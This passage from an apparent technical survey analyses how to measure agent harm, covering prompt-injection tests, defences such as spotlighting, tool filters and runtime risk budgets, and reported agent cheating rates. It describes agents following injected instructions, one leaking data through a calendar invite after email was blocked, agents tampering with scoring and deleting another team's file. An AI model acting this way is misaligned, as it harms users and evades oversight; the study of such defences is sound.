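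Owiredu-Ashley ran 410 episodes in AgentDojo's workspace, using five injection tasks and four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model fees came to less than $15. Of these episodes, 300 compared no defence with spotlighting, which puts special markers around outside data and tells the model to ignore instructions within them. The other 110 tested a tool filter on GPT-4o mini alone. The other three models stayed at L0 in all 200 of their episodes, so every harmful action came from GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four:

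| GPT-4o mini | Episodes | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 50 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| No defence (tool-filter test) | 55 | 28 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Tool filter | 55 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

### What the grades add

The tool filter cut the ASR from 40% to 0%, but one episode still reached L4. The filter had removed the agent's ability to send email, so the agent created a calendar event called "Important message!" and invited the attacker's address. AgentDojo checked only for an email and scored the attack as a failure. One episode is little evidence of how often such leaks happen, but it shows that they can happen even when the ASR is zero.

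Owiredu-Ashley concludes from too little data that the attacks that succeeded despite spotlighting were more dangerous. With spotlighting, the ASR fell from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three, with 50 episodes in each group. If spotlighting had no effect on severe episodes, a split of the four at least this uneven would occur by chance 62% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The fall in ASR, from 24 successes to 20, could easily be chance as well (p ≈ 0.55). Even if the true rates of severe episodes were 2% and 6%, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 370 episodes in each group.

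By contrast, the drop from 22 successful attacks to none under the tool filter is far too large to be due to chance. The study therefore supports the tool filter, despite one known weakness, but doesn't establish whether spotlighting makes severe harm more or less likely.

The counts also give a stronger reason to grade severity than the spotlighting result does. Without a defence, the first group had 35 episodes at L3 or above but only 24 successful attacks by AgentDojo's count, so at least 11 harmful episodes counted as failed attacks. With spotlighting, at least 11 did too. One likely reason is that two of the five injection tasks required the agent to send information out and then delete something. An agent that sent the information but deleted nothing would have leaked the data and still failed the attacker's full task.

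A separate ASR for each model shows which one is dangerous just as well as grading does, with 48% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for the other three. Owiredu-Ashley also cites this as an advantage of grading, but compares grading with an ASR averaged over all four models, which would hide the difference.

### Can language models assign the grades?

A language model might be able to grade episodes that no program can. Owiredu-Ashley gave three models plain descriptions of 188 episodes, all 94 above L0 and 94 harmless ones. The models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each model chose the same level as the program in at least 86% of episodes, and when the models erred, they tended to rate episodes as too severe.

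Most of this agreement, however, concerns the easy distinction between a leak and no harm. Of the 94 harmful episodes, 11 were at L3, 79 at L4, one at L5, three at L6 and none at L1 or L2. The alpha is therefore weak evidence that the judges can place episodes across the whole scale.

All three judges rated every L6 episode as L4. Owiredu-Ashley interprets this as a failure to recognise escalation. That may be right, but it rests on three episodes, and the definition of L6 could be part of the cause. In the study's table of tools, emailing information to an outsider is L4 and deleting an email is L3. Someone who graded the two actions separately would not see the deletion as an escalation and could reasonably rate the episode L4.

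The scale also leaves out the size of the harm. An agent that loses $500 by paying the wrong person and one that loses $100,000 the same way are both rated L4. The levels are also only ranks, so L4 is not necessarily twice as bad as L2, which makes an average of levels hard to interpret.

### Multiplying probability by severity

Rabanser and colleagues assign numbers to severity in their safety score, which is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. They do not study deliberate attacks, so the score covers only harm that occurs without one. A language model checks each task for violations of set rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

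A score of 0.98 can therefore mean low-severity violations in 8% of tasks or high-severity ones in 2%. Reporting probability and average severity separately would distinguish these cases, but average severity can mislead by itself. If an agent has nine low-severity violations and one high-severity violation, its average severity is 0.325. Fixing the nine minor ones raises the average to 1, although the agent has become safer. The product of probability and average severity still falls, because the probability decreases by a larger factor than the average severity increases.

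Rabanser and colleagues report the score separately from their reliability average because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon", and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. The score is still an expectation. A task without a violation has a severity of zero, so the product is the average severity over all tasks. Reporting safety separately doesn't make the score a tail measure, which would cover only the worst tasks.

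The three severity weights also understate large losses. If a $500 loss counts as medium and a $100,000 loss as high, agent A scores 0.99 and agent B scores 0.9999. Their expected losses in dollars are equal, but B looks a hundred times safer because the weights treat its losses as twice as bad as A's instead of 200 times as bad. Because of the cap at 1, B's score would stay the same even if its loss were $10 million.

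### Cheating rates

Gray Swan's public tracker of safety tests, launched in December 2026, includes a test for harmful behaviour without an attacker. It measures how often an agent engages in reward hacking, which means cheating on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

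Gray Swan defines these rates as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios, so they do not grade severity. In one example from Faisal's article, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That run counts the same as one in which an agent cheats without destroying anything. The average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

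The rate may still be worth watching because minor cheating may predict worse behaviour. Cawley (2026) takes this view in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some support from Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That makes a high rate a reasonable warning sign, but it gives no way to convert 4.1% into an expected loss.

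Cheating rates also depend heavily on test conditions, including the instructions and the behaviour of other agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found that stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they increased it in four models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for agents that share their work.

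The harm from each instance of cheating can change too. The UK's AI Security Institute found that frontier models cheated in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

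## Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Severity grades rank harms but don't measure their size. Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) are calculated from losses in dollars or another unit, and they describe only the tail, the worst part of the loss distribution. Both need a tail level, the percentage that marks where the tail begins. At 99%, the tail is the worst 1% of episodes.

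VaR is the smallest loss that is not exceeded with a probability at least equal to the tail level. If L is the loss and β is the tail level,

VaR_β = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β.

CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the tail. It equals the average of the VaRs at every level from β to 100%:

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × the integral of VaR_u from u = β to u = 1.

VaR gives only the loss at which the tail starts, so it can't distinguish a tail of slightly worse losses from a tail of overwhelming ones (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*). Regulators wrote VaR into banking rules anyway, but *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) reports that the Basel Committee changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. The paper recommends CVaR and related measures for robots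 too, partly because CVaR, unlike VaR, satisfies the axioms of a coherent risk measure.

The average loss in the tail is easy to miscalculate when losses take only a few distinct values. Agent A loses $500 in 2% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so at a tail level of 95%, the worst 5% of episodes must include 3% with no loss. The average over that tail is 2/5 of $500, or $200. Using the VaR as a cutoff gives the wrong answer here. A's 95% VaR is $0, so averaging all losses at or above it includes every episode and gives $10, while averaging only the losses above it gives $500.

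Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this problem:

CVaR_β = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − β).

It can be read as a choice of how much money to set aside. The operator sets aside t dollars and, at a tail level of 99%, pays a penalty of $100 for each dollar of expected loss beyond t. For agent A, setting aside nothing costs $10/0.01 = $1,000, setting aside $250 costs $250 + $500 = $750, and setting aside $500 costs $500, which is the minimum. A's 99% CVaR is therefore $500. The VaR is the smallest t that achieves this minimum, which is also $500 here.

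Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extended it to discrete losses like those of agents A and B. A developer can replace the expectation with an average over test episodes and find the t that minimizes the result, without calculating the VaR first.

### Conventions that differ between papers

Some authors define these statistics on utility or profit instead of loss, so higher values are better. For example, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines VaR as the largest utility that an action achieves with at least a given probability.

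Many papers define the level as the fraction of outcomes in the tail, while others use the fraction outside it. Majumdar and Pavone's CVaR at level 0.05, for example, is the same as a 95% CVaR. Raising the level therefore widens the tail under the first convention and narrows it under the second.

The terminology also varies. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses "conditional value-at-risk" for the first of the two shortcuts above, the average of all losses at least as bad as the VaR, and reserves "expected shortfall" for the version that handles lumps properly. Comparing two published figures therefore requires checking their formulas first.

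### Agents A and B in the tail

Agent A loses $500 in 2% of episodes and agent B loses $100,000 in 0.01%, so each loses $10 per episode on average. Their tail statistics are:

| Tail level | Tail | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Worst 1 in 20 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 99% | Worst 1 in 100 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | Worst 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $10,000 |
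| 99.99% | Worst 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $100,000 |

Agent B looks perfectly safe by VaR at all four levels, and would look just as safe if its rare loss were $10 million. Its VaR also jumps from $0 to $100,000 once the tail level passes 99.99%. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this kind of instability distressing in a measure that people may stake enormous sums on.

CVaR distinguishes the two agents better than VaR does, but only at higher confidence levels. At 95%, CVaR is $200 for both agents. At 99%, B's CVaR is twice A's, and at 99.99% it is 200 times A's.

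The tie at 95% is no accident. If the chance of any loss is no greater than the tail fraction, all of an agent's harm falls inside the tail, and the rest of the tail consists of harmless episodes. Then

CVaR_β = E[L]/(1 − β), whenever P(L > 0) ≤ 1 − β.

When agents cause harm in a smaller fraction of episodes than the tail covers, each agent's CVaR is its mean loss divided by the tail fraction. Dividing every mean by the same number doesn't change the order, so CVaR ranks these agents exactly as the mean does. For example, a 95% CVaR, which is a common default, gives the same ranking as the mean for agents that cause harm in fewer than 5% of episodes.

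The choice of tail level can even reverse a ranking. Suppose agent B's loss were slightly rarer, at 0.009% of episodes, so that its mean loss fell to $9. B would then rank as safer than A at the 95% level, with a CVaR of $180 against A's $200, but as riskier at the 99% level, with $900 against $500. The ranking changes at a tail level of 98.2%, and there is no mathematical reason to choose a level above that point rather than below it.

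CVaR also adds little when episodes are scored only as pass or fail. If a harmful episode counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, CVaR is the failure rate divided by the tail fraction, capped at 1. An agent that fails in 2% of episodes has a 95% CVaR of 0.4, and every agent that fails in 5% or more has a CVaR of 1. Tail statistics need a measure of severity, which most agent benchmarks don't produce.

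*SHARP* (2026) studies social harm in the text that language models write. It computes conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level, which is the average harm over the worst 5% of prompts, and finds that models with similar average risk differ widely in this tail. The 95% level probably works there because many prompts produce at least some measured harm. When the same study used the probability of any harm, which can't exceed 1, most models' CVaR was above 0.96, so their scores could differ only slightly.

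### Choosing the tail level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing the level based on how the model will be used. Medical or legal advice needs a narrow tail, because even a small chance of severe harm may be unacceptable. Casual conversation and creative writing can use a wide one, because too much caution makes a model less helpful. The paper presents a single model whose caution users can adjust after training, so developers don't have to choose one level in advance.

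For agents, exposure is a more concrete basis for choosing the confidence level. An operator who reviews an agent after every 1,000 episodes might use 99.9%, so that the tail contains about one episode per review. An operator who runs 10,000 episodes between reviews might use 99.99%. The level should also be high enough that the tail is narrower than the share of episodes with small, routine losses. Otherwise, CVaR will equal the mean or be close to it. Tail losses at these levels are hard to estimate because a test of 1,000 episodes will usually contain none from agent B's tail.

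At a high tail level, CVaR can stay the same even when losses become more frequent. At 99.99%, it averages only the worst one in 10,000 episodes. If an update made agent A lose $500 in 10% of episodes instead of 2%, its CVaR would remain $500, although its mean loss would rise fivefold. Reporting the mean alongside CVaR would reveal the increase.

### Weighting the whole distribution

Spectral risk measures avoid the sharp boundary at the start of the tail. Acerbi, who introduced them, takes a weighted average of VaR across all levels:

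spectral risk = the integral of φ(u) × VaR_u from u = 0 to u = 1.

Acerbi proves that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if its weights φ(u) are never negative, never fall as losses get worse, and add up to 1. Acerbi summarises this rule as giving "bigger weights to worse cases". CVaR is the special case with no weight before the tail and equal weight throughout it. VaR breaks the rule because it puts all its weight on a single level and none on the worse ones.

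Any average of CVaRs at different levels is also a spectral measure. For example, averaging the four CVaRs in the table gives $425 for agent A and $27,800 for agent B, but 90% of B's figure comes from the 99.99% level. Averaging replaces the choice of a level with a choice of weights, and the comparison between the agents then depends on those weights.

Little advice exists on how to set the weights. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) compared weights derived from two standard models of risk aversion. Weights based on exponential utility had sensible properties, but those based on power utility could have perverse ones.

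### Choosing between chains of agents

Researchers have started to apply these statistics to systems in which several agents work in sequence. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) represents the possible sequences as a graph, where each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is one way to complete the task. In one example, a system has to plot a country's literacy rate over five decades. It can get the data from UNESCO or the World Bank, with a different pair of agents for each source. The loss is the amount of information the agents make up.

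The loss of a path is the largest loss of any agent on it. This definition suits requirements that no agent should ever seriously violate, such as keeping a drone away from obstacles. It suits money less well, because five agents that each lose $500 would count as a $500 loss. Shabadi and Alur accept that a sum is the natural choice for costs.

The aim is to find the path with the lowest VaR or CVaR. Checking every path is slow because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The BucketedVaR algorithm instead divides the tail fraction among the agents on a path. For example, with a 10% tail, if the first agent exceeds some loss in 4% of runs and the second exceeds another loss in 6%, the path exceeds the larger of the two losses in at most 10% of runs. The algorithm divides the 10% into small portions, or buckets, and works through the graph from the start. At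 each point, it keeps the best partial path for each amount of the tail fraction used so far.

This bound holds however the agents' failures are related, but it is tight only if they are nearly independent. In simulations, it remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5, but not when the losses were perfectly correlated. Agents that share a language model may well fail together, and the algorithm would then overstate the risk.

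Shabadi and Alur tested the method on simulated control tasks, including navigation through rooms, a robot arm and a game of carrying boxes. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning and were not language models. BucketedVaR found the same best path as an exhaustive search in every task, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. That accuracy is good for a 10% tail, but an error of two percentage points would be 200 times the width of a 0.01% tail.

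If agents A and B were alternative paths, minimising VaR at 99% would select B, whose VaR is $0. CVaR should correct this, but Shabadi and Alur approximate it by averaging the VaRs at the edges of the buckets. With a 1% tail and 100 buckets, the narrowest bucket covers 0.01% of episodes. B's VaR is $0 at every edge, so its approximate CVaR is also $0, although its true CVaR is $1,000. Using more buckets fixes this if the narrowest covers a smaller fraction of episodes than the probability of the catastrophe, but an operator who doesn't know that probability can't tell how many buckets are enough.

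### A risk budget for every step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail statistic to control language-model agents while they run. Its method, TAS, gives each episode a budget of 20 risk points and checks every step against the remaining budget.

TAS first scores each step. Rules sort tool calls into four risk levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, then multiply the points by a factor for the type of operation, from 0.8 for reading to 2.2 for irreversible actions. They apply further factors if the call reaches outside the organisation or contains personal data, and add as many as two points for a risky word in the tool's name. A low-risk search scores 0.4 points. Emailing an outside address scores at least 39, almost twice the whole budget. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, also rates each call, and TAS combines its rating with the rule-based score.

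For each proposed action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs from the agent, calculates the cost of each, and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. If that average is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the action and TAS subtracts its cost from the budget. If the two are equal, the agent takes the action and then stops. If the average is above the budget, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After several rejections (three, for example), TAS ends the episode with a safe fallback response.

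The weighted average that Pan and colleagues describe as a spectral risk measure is almost the same as a 95% CVaR. Its weights grow as e^u, which rises by only 5% between u = 0.95 and u = 1, so the result can be at most about 2.5% higher than with equal weights.

The main results are attack-success rates on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents. Direct injection puts the attack in the user's prompt, and indirect injection puts it in material that the agent reads:

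| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, TAS | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 43.50% | 45.50% | 13.95% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50% | 48.35% | 23.75% | 17.05% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% | 40.35% | 62.00% | 45.65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 48.40% | 63.15% | 42.25% |
| Average | 76.89% | 45.15% | 48.60% | 29.73% |

On average, TAS therefore cut ASR by 41% for direct attacks and 39% for indirect ones. Pan and colleagues report improvements of 47.95% and 70.25%, but these figures don't match their own table. Without an attack, agents completed about the same share of tasks with TAS as without it. On AgentDojo, TAS reduced GPT-4o's ASR from 47.5% to 3.9% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed. The main drawback was that TAS used 2.3 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

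These are good results for a defence against prompt injection, but a method could halve ASR by stopping only the mildest attacks, which would leave the tail of losses just as bad.

Pan and colleagues report the tail of cost only as a set of curves for direct injection. The curves plot each level of risk cost against the chance of reaching it, and TAS has the lowest tail for all four models. No table gives a VaR, CVaR or spectral risk for any agent. The costs come from the same scorer that TAS uses to reject steps, and a method that blocks high-scoring steps will almost inevitably have fewer high scores, whether or not it prevents more harm.

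The paper's table of false positives and false negatives repeats earlier results under new names, so an independent check of the scorer would still help. For every method, the false negative rate equals the ASR on AgentDojo, and the false positive rate is 100% minus the share of tasks completed.

The most direct evidence for using a tail statistic is a test in which Pan and colleagues replaced it with the average. GPT-4o's attack success rate under direct injection rose from 40% to 72%. However, the average of the 200 costs can't be higher than the average of the worst 5%, so keeping the budget at 20 made the check looser. A fairer test would have lowered the budget until both versions blocked the same number of harmless steps.

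Another test removed the spectral weights, and GPT-4o's ASR rose to 67.5%. A change of at most 2.5% in the risk estimate is unlikely to have such a large effect. All four models also completed fewer ordinary tasks without the weights, although a looser check should have let them complete at least as many. The test probably changed something besides the weights.

Even if the scorer were perfect, checking each step would not control the tail risk of the episode. Suppose each of ten steps has a 4% chance of losing 24 points and otherwise loses nothing. The 95% CVaR of one step is 19.2 points, which is within the budget of 20, so each step passes until a loss occurs. The chance of a loss somewhere in the episode is 34%, so the episode's 95% CVaR is 24 points, over the budget.

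### Approving a plan and then rejecting it

There is a related problem when someone uses CVaR to choose between plans and then recalculates it during the episode. Suppose an agent pays invoices. In 2% of episodes, it finds that the supplier has a new bank account, and then there is a 10% chance that the account is fraudulent and the payment loses $10,000. The agent could instead stop and ask a human whenever it finds a new account, which always costs $2,000 in delays and staff time. The operator compares the two plans by 95% CVaR:

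| | Before the episode | After finding a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss if the agent pays | $20 | $1,000 |
| Mean loss if it asks | $40 | $2,000 |
| 95% CVaR if the agent pays | $400 | $10,000 |
| 95% CVaR if it asks | $800 | $2,000 |

Paying ranks better by CVaR before the episode, but asking ranks better once the agent finds a new account, even though the operator's original plan already allowed for new accounts. The ranking changes because fraud is rarer than the 5% tail before the episode, so CVaR ranks the plans by their means. After the discovery, the chance of fraud is 10%, and the tail consists entirely of $10,000 losses. Paying ranks better by the mean at both points.

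*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls a decision maker time-consistent if it later makes the choices it assumed when planning. Without time consistency, an agent may abandon its plans or have to spend resources binding itself to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives an example in which a trader uses a 60% CVaR to plan how to hedge an option over two periods. After the first price change, applying the same CVaR leads to a different hedge from the one planned.

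This problem arises when CVaR guides decisions during an episode. A safety team might then approve a workflow that its own monitor keeps interrupting. A developer who calculates CVaR once, to decide whether to release an agent, doesn't have this problem.

The usual remedy is a recursive risk measure, which evaluates the last decision first, replaces everything that follows it with a single risk figure, and then applies the same rule one step earlier. In the invoice example, paying a new account has a CVaR of $10,000 and asking has a CVaR of $2,000. Before the episode, the chance of facing this decision is 2%, and applying CVaR again gives $4,000 for the plan to pay and $800 for the plan to ask, so asking is now better at both points.

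This consistency makes the number harder to interpret. The $4,000 is a CVaR of a CVaR, which in this example equals the average loss in the worst 0.5% of episodes, a tail ten times narrower than the 5% the operator chose. The average loss in the worst 5% is still $400, so an operator who wants that figure should keep the ordinary CVaR as well.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a recursive risk measure to calculate a toll for each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. Each action with outside effects has a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The toll is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking the safe default. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the operator can't choose whichever one makes the toll look smallest.

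Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)], where a higher γ means more aversion to large losses. It is time-consistent and has no tail level. Agent B has a higher risk than agent A for any positive γ, but the gap depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1/$50,000, the risk is about $10 for A and $32 for B, while with γ = 1/$10,000 it is about $10 for A and $11,600 for B. The measure is not coherent, because doubling every loss can more than double the risk.

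The agent starts with a toll budget. Before each action, the system calculates an upper estimate of the toll. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the system deducts it and the agent may act. Otherwise, the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. Chen also proposes charging tolls on cumulative exposure, so that an agent can't reduce its toll by splitting one large payment into ten small ones. This works only within a defined boundary, such as one company's payments over a set period, and the contract has to stop agents from moving payments outside it.

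Chen proves that if all the upper estimates hold with a given probability, then the total of the true tolls stays within the budget with at least that probability. Chen leaves experiments to a companion paper and does not claim that tolls will reduce an agent's losses. An agent might respond to tolls by causing harm elsewhere or refusing to do anything. The upper estimates are also hard to guarantee. Standard statistical methods for producing them assume that new cases resemble past ones, and an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the tolls breaks that assumption.

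## Whether the axioms of financial risk fit harm

CVaR owes much of its standing to a short list of axioms. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. If ρ(X) is the risk of a loss X, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if X is no larger than Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
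- Translation invariance: a certain loss of c adds exactly c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. Equally, setting c aside in advance lowers the risk by c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. Suppose an operator runs three independent copies of agent A, which loses $500 in 2% of episodes. At 95%, each copy has a VaR of $0. The chance that at least one of the three loses money is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, so the VaR of their combined loss is $500. An operator who added up the separate VaRs would record no risk. CVaR is subadditive in this example. It is $200 for each copy and about $512 for the three together, which is less than the $600 total of the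 separate CVaRs.

### The argument for robots

The axioms came from finance, and Majumdar and Pavone argue that the same axioms should apply to autonomous robots. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The risk is the size of the deposit, and they assume that all costs are in money.

Each axiom then becomes a plausible rule about deposits. A self-driving car that costs more than another in both sun and rain needs at least as large a deposit. A fixed fee raises the deposit by the amount of the fee. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the deposit by 100. Two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may make up for the other's failure.

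Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. Comonotone additivity requires the deposit for two costs that always rise and fall together to equal the sum of their separate deposits. Law invariance requires the same deposit for any two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs.

Measures that break the axioms can lead to absurd choices. Some roboticists measure risk by adding the variance of the cost to its mean. With four equally likely outcomes, a robot using that measure would prefer costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 to costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, although the second set is never worse. A robot using VaR at the 70% level could accept a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion instead of 3 to lower the cost of another outcome by 0.01.

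These examples are good reasons to avoid the two measures, but very different measures still satisfy all six axioms, including the mean and the worst case. A developer who accepts every axiom could still use the mean and conclude that agents A and B are equally safe. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the right measure for each application from how people judge risks there.

Coherent measures are also useful when probabilities are uncertain, because each one equals the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 99%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the original estimate. For example, agent B's 99% CVaR is $1,000, which is its expected loss if the chance of a loss rises from 0.01% to 1%. Considering the worst case suits agents that face attackers, but the factor of 100 comes from the 99% level, not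 from knowledge of what attackers can do.

### Worse in every outcome, or twice as bad

Of the four axioms, monotonicity carries over to harm most easily. An agent that does at least as much harm as another in every situation should never count as safer. But the axiom settles few real comparisons, especially when there are several kinds of harm. If one agent leaks more data and another loses more money, neither is worse in every respect.

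Positive homogeneity is harmless as a rule for changing units, but it is more doubtful for large harms. For a firm that has only $1 million, losing $10 million may be far more than 100 times as bad as losing $100,000. Anyone who wants large losses to count more than proportionally can use a measure that drops the axiom, such as the entropic measure in Chen's tolls.

Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity for a different reason, arguing that risk grows faster than deployment size because human reviewers run out of time and the agents' areas of access begin to overlap. Losses may well grow that way, but positive homogeneity only concerns how a risk measure responds when losses are scaled. If doubling a deployment triples every loss, its CVaR also triples, as positive homogeneity requires.

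### Losses that no reserve can cancel

Translation invariance works for money because a dollar of reserve cancels a dollar of loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing cancels harm from agents in this way, first because different kinds of harm have no common unit.

Their second reason is that the protections are not interchangeable. A bank can spend a dollar of capital on any loss, but an hour of human review can't restore a deleted file, and a backup can't recall an email. The amount of harm each unit of protection removes also varies. In one of their simulations, extra review capacity cut the 99% VaR of financial loss by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 once reviewers were checking most of the risky actions.

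The third reason is that some harm cannot be undone. A reserve covers a loss after it happens, but no payment can make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nothing plays the role of capital for this kind of harm and that operators must prevent it.

They therefore replace the single risk figure with a set:

ρ(X) = all combinations of controls m for which the remaining harm X(m) is acceptable.

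A combination m of controls specifies, for example, how much human review there is and how much of the agent's work the operator can undo. Harm is acceptable if each kind stays below its own tail limit and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe stays below a fixed ceiling. Adding more of any control never makes an acceptable combination unacceptable, so the important combinations are those on the boundary of the acceptable set, where cutting one control requires adding another.

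Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent and set a $2,500 limit on the tail of financial loss and a limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 episodes. They found that 53% of the combinations of review and reversibility they tried were acceptable. But below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility was enough. A single score that averaged the two controls would not have shown this minimum.

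The choice of tail statistic mattered even more. The 53% came from a $2,500 limit on VaR. Review and reversibility could not bring CVaR within the same limit. Without any controls, the 99% CVaR was about $166,000, nearly ten times the VaR. The difference came from rare, irreversible payments, typically about $80,000. Review made these payments rare enough that they no longer affected the VaR, but those that remained kept the CVaR above the limit.

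An operator still has to choose one combination from the set. *Risk Measures and Efficient use of Capital* (Artzner, Delbaen and Koch-Medina, 2009) addresses a similar problem with reserves in several currencies. It defines risk as the lowest cost of making a position acceptable with a mix of assets. Nagaraj and Lee also pick the lowest-cost acceptable combination, so their method still produces a single number, the cost of the controls. The judgements about harm go into setting the limits.

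Those limits still imply trade-offs. In the worked solution, relaxing the limit on data exposure by one unit would save 0.48 units of cost, and relaxing the limit on compliance breaches by one unit would save 0.30. A board that keeps both limits has in effect decided that preventing the extra unit of each harm is worth at least the saving it gives up. The method's advantage is that the board sets each limit openly and can forbid some harms regardless of cost.

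### The claim that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, in their model, only prevention can bring irreversible harm within the limit. Let θ be the smallest catastrophic loss and p the highest chance of a catastrophe in any attack scenario considered. Without prevention, the CVaR of financial loss at tail level β is at least

θ × min(1, p/(1 − β)).

They set θ at $50,000, p at just under 0.6% and β at 99%. The CVaR is then at least about $29,700, roughly 12 times the $2,500 limit, however much the operator spends on review and reversibility. A designer can do this calculation before building anything, so it is a useful early test.

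The proof assumes that review and reversibility have no effect on catastrophic actions, which makes its conclusion close to true by definition. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q and review can partly replace prevention. Their earlier simulation had reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examined.

Blocking 90% of the catastrophic losses would not be enough here. Their simulated CVaR was about $148,000, so review would have to stop roughly 98% of them to meet the limit. But prevention is not absolute in the worked solution either, since it removes 99.1% of the catastrophic harm. Nagaraj and Lee also count a separate approval process for irreversible actions as prevention if it is outside the agent's control, so a person who has to approve every large payment would be a preventive control.

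The result therefore supports the narrower rule that a control against an irreversible act has to work before the act. At PocketOS, a mandatory human confirmation or a token without permission to delete the volume would have met this condition, but an alert after the deletion would not.

### Compensation, and who receives it

One reply to Nagaraj and Lee is that people routinely put prices on irreversible harm. The loss from an irreversible act can sometimes be repaired. Their own example of a catastrophe is a payment that cannot be recalled, but an operator with a reserve can refund the customer.

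Privacy is a harder case, but losses of privacy also have prices. Xu and colleagues list a $575 million settlement for the Equifax data breach and a $725 million settlement over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. Neither payment made anyone's data private again, but the settlements show that a company can estimate its liability for a leak, set money aside for it and insure part of it.

This reply works for the operator's accounts, where a dollar in the reserve cancels a dollar of liability. It is much weaker for the victims, because that dollar may cancel much less than a dollar of harm. A settlement depends on the law, the evidence and how many people sue, as well as on how badly the leak hurt the victims. Someone who loses a job five years later because of a leaked medical record may receive nothing.

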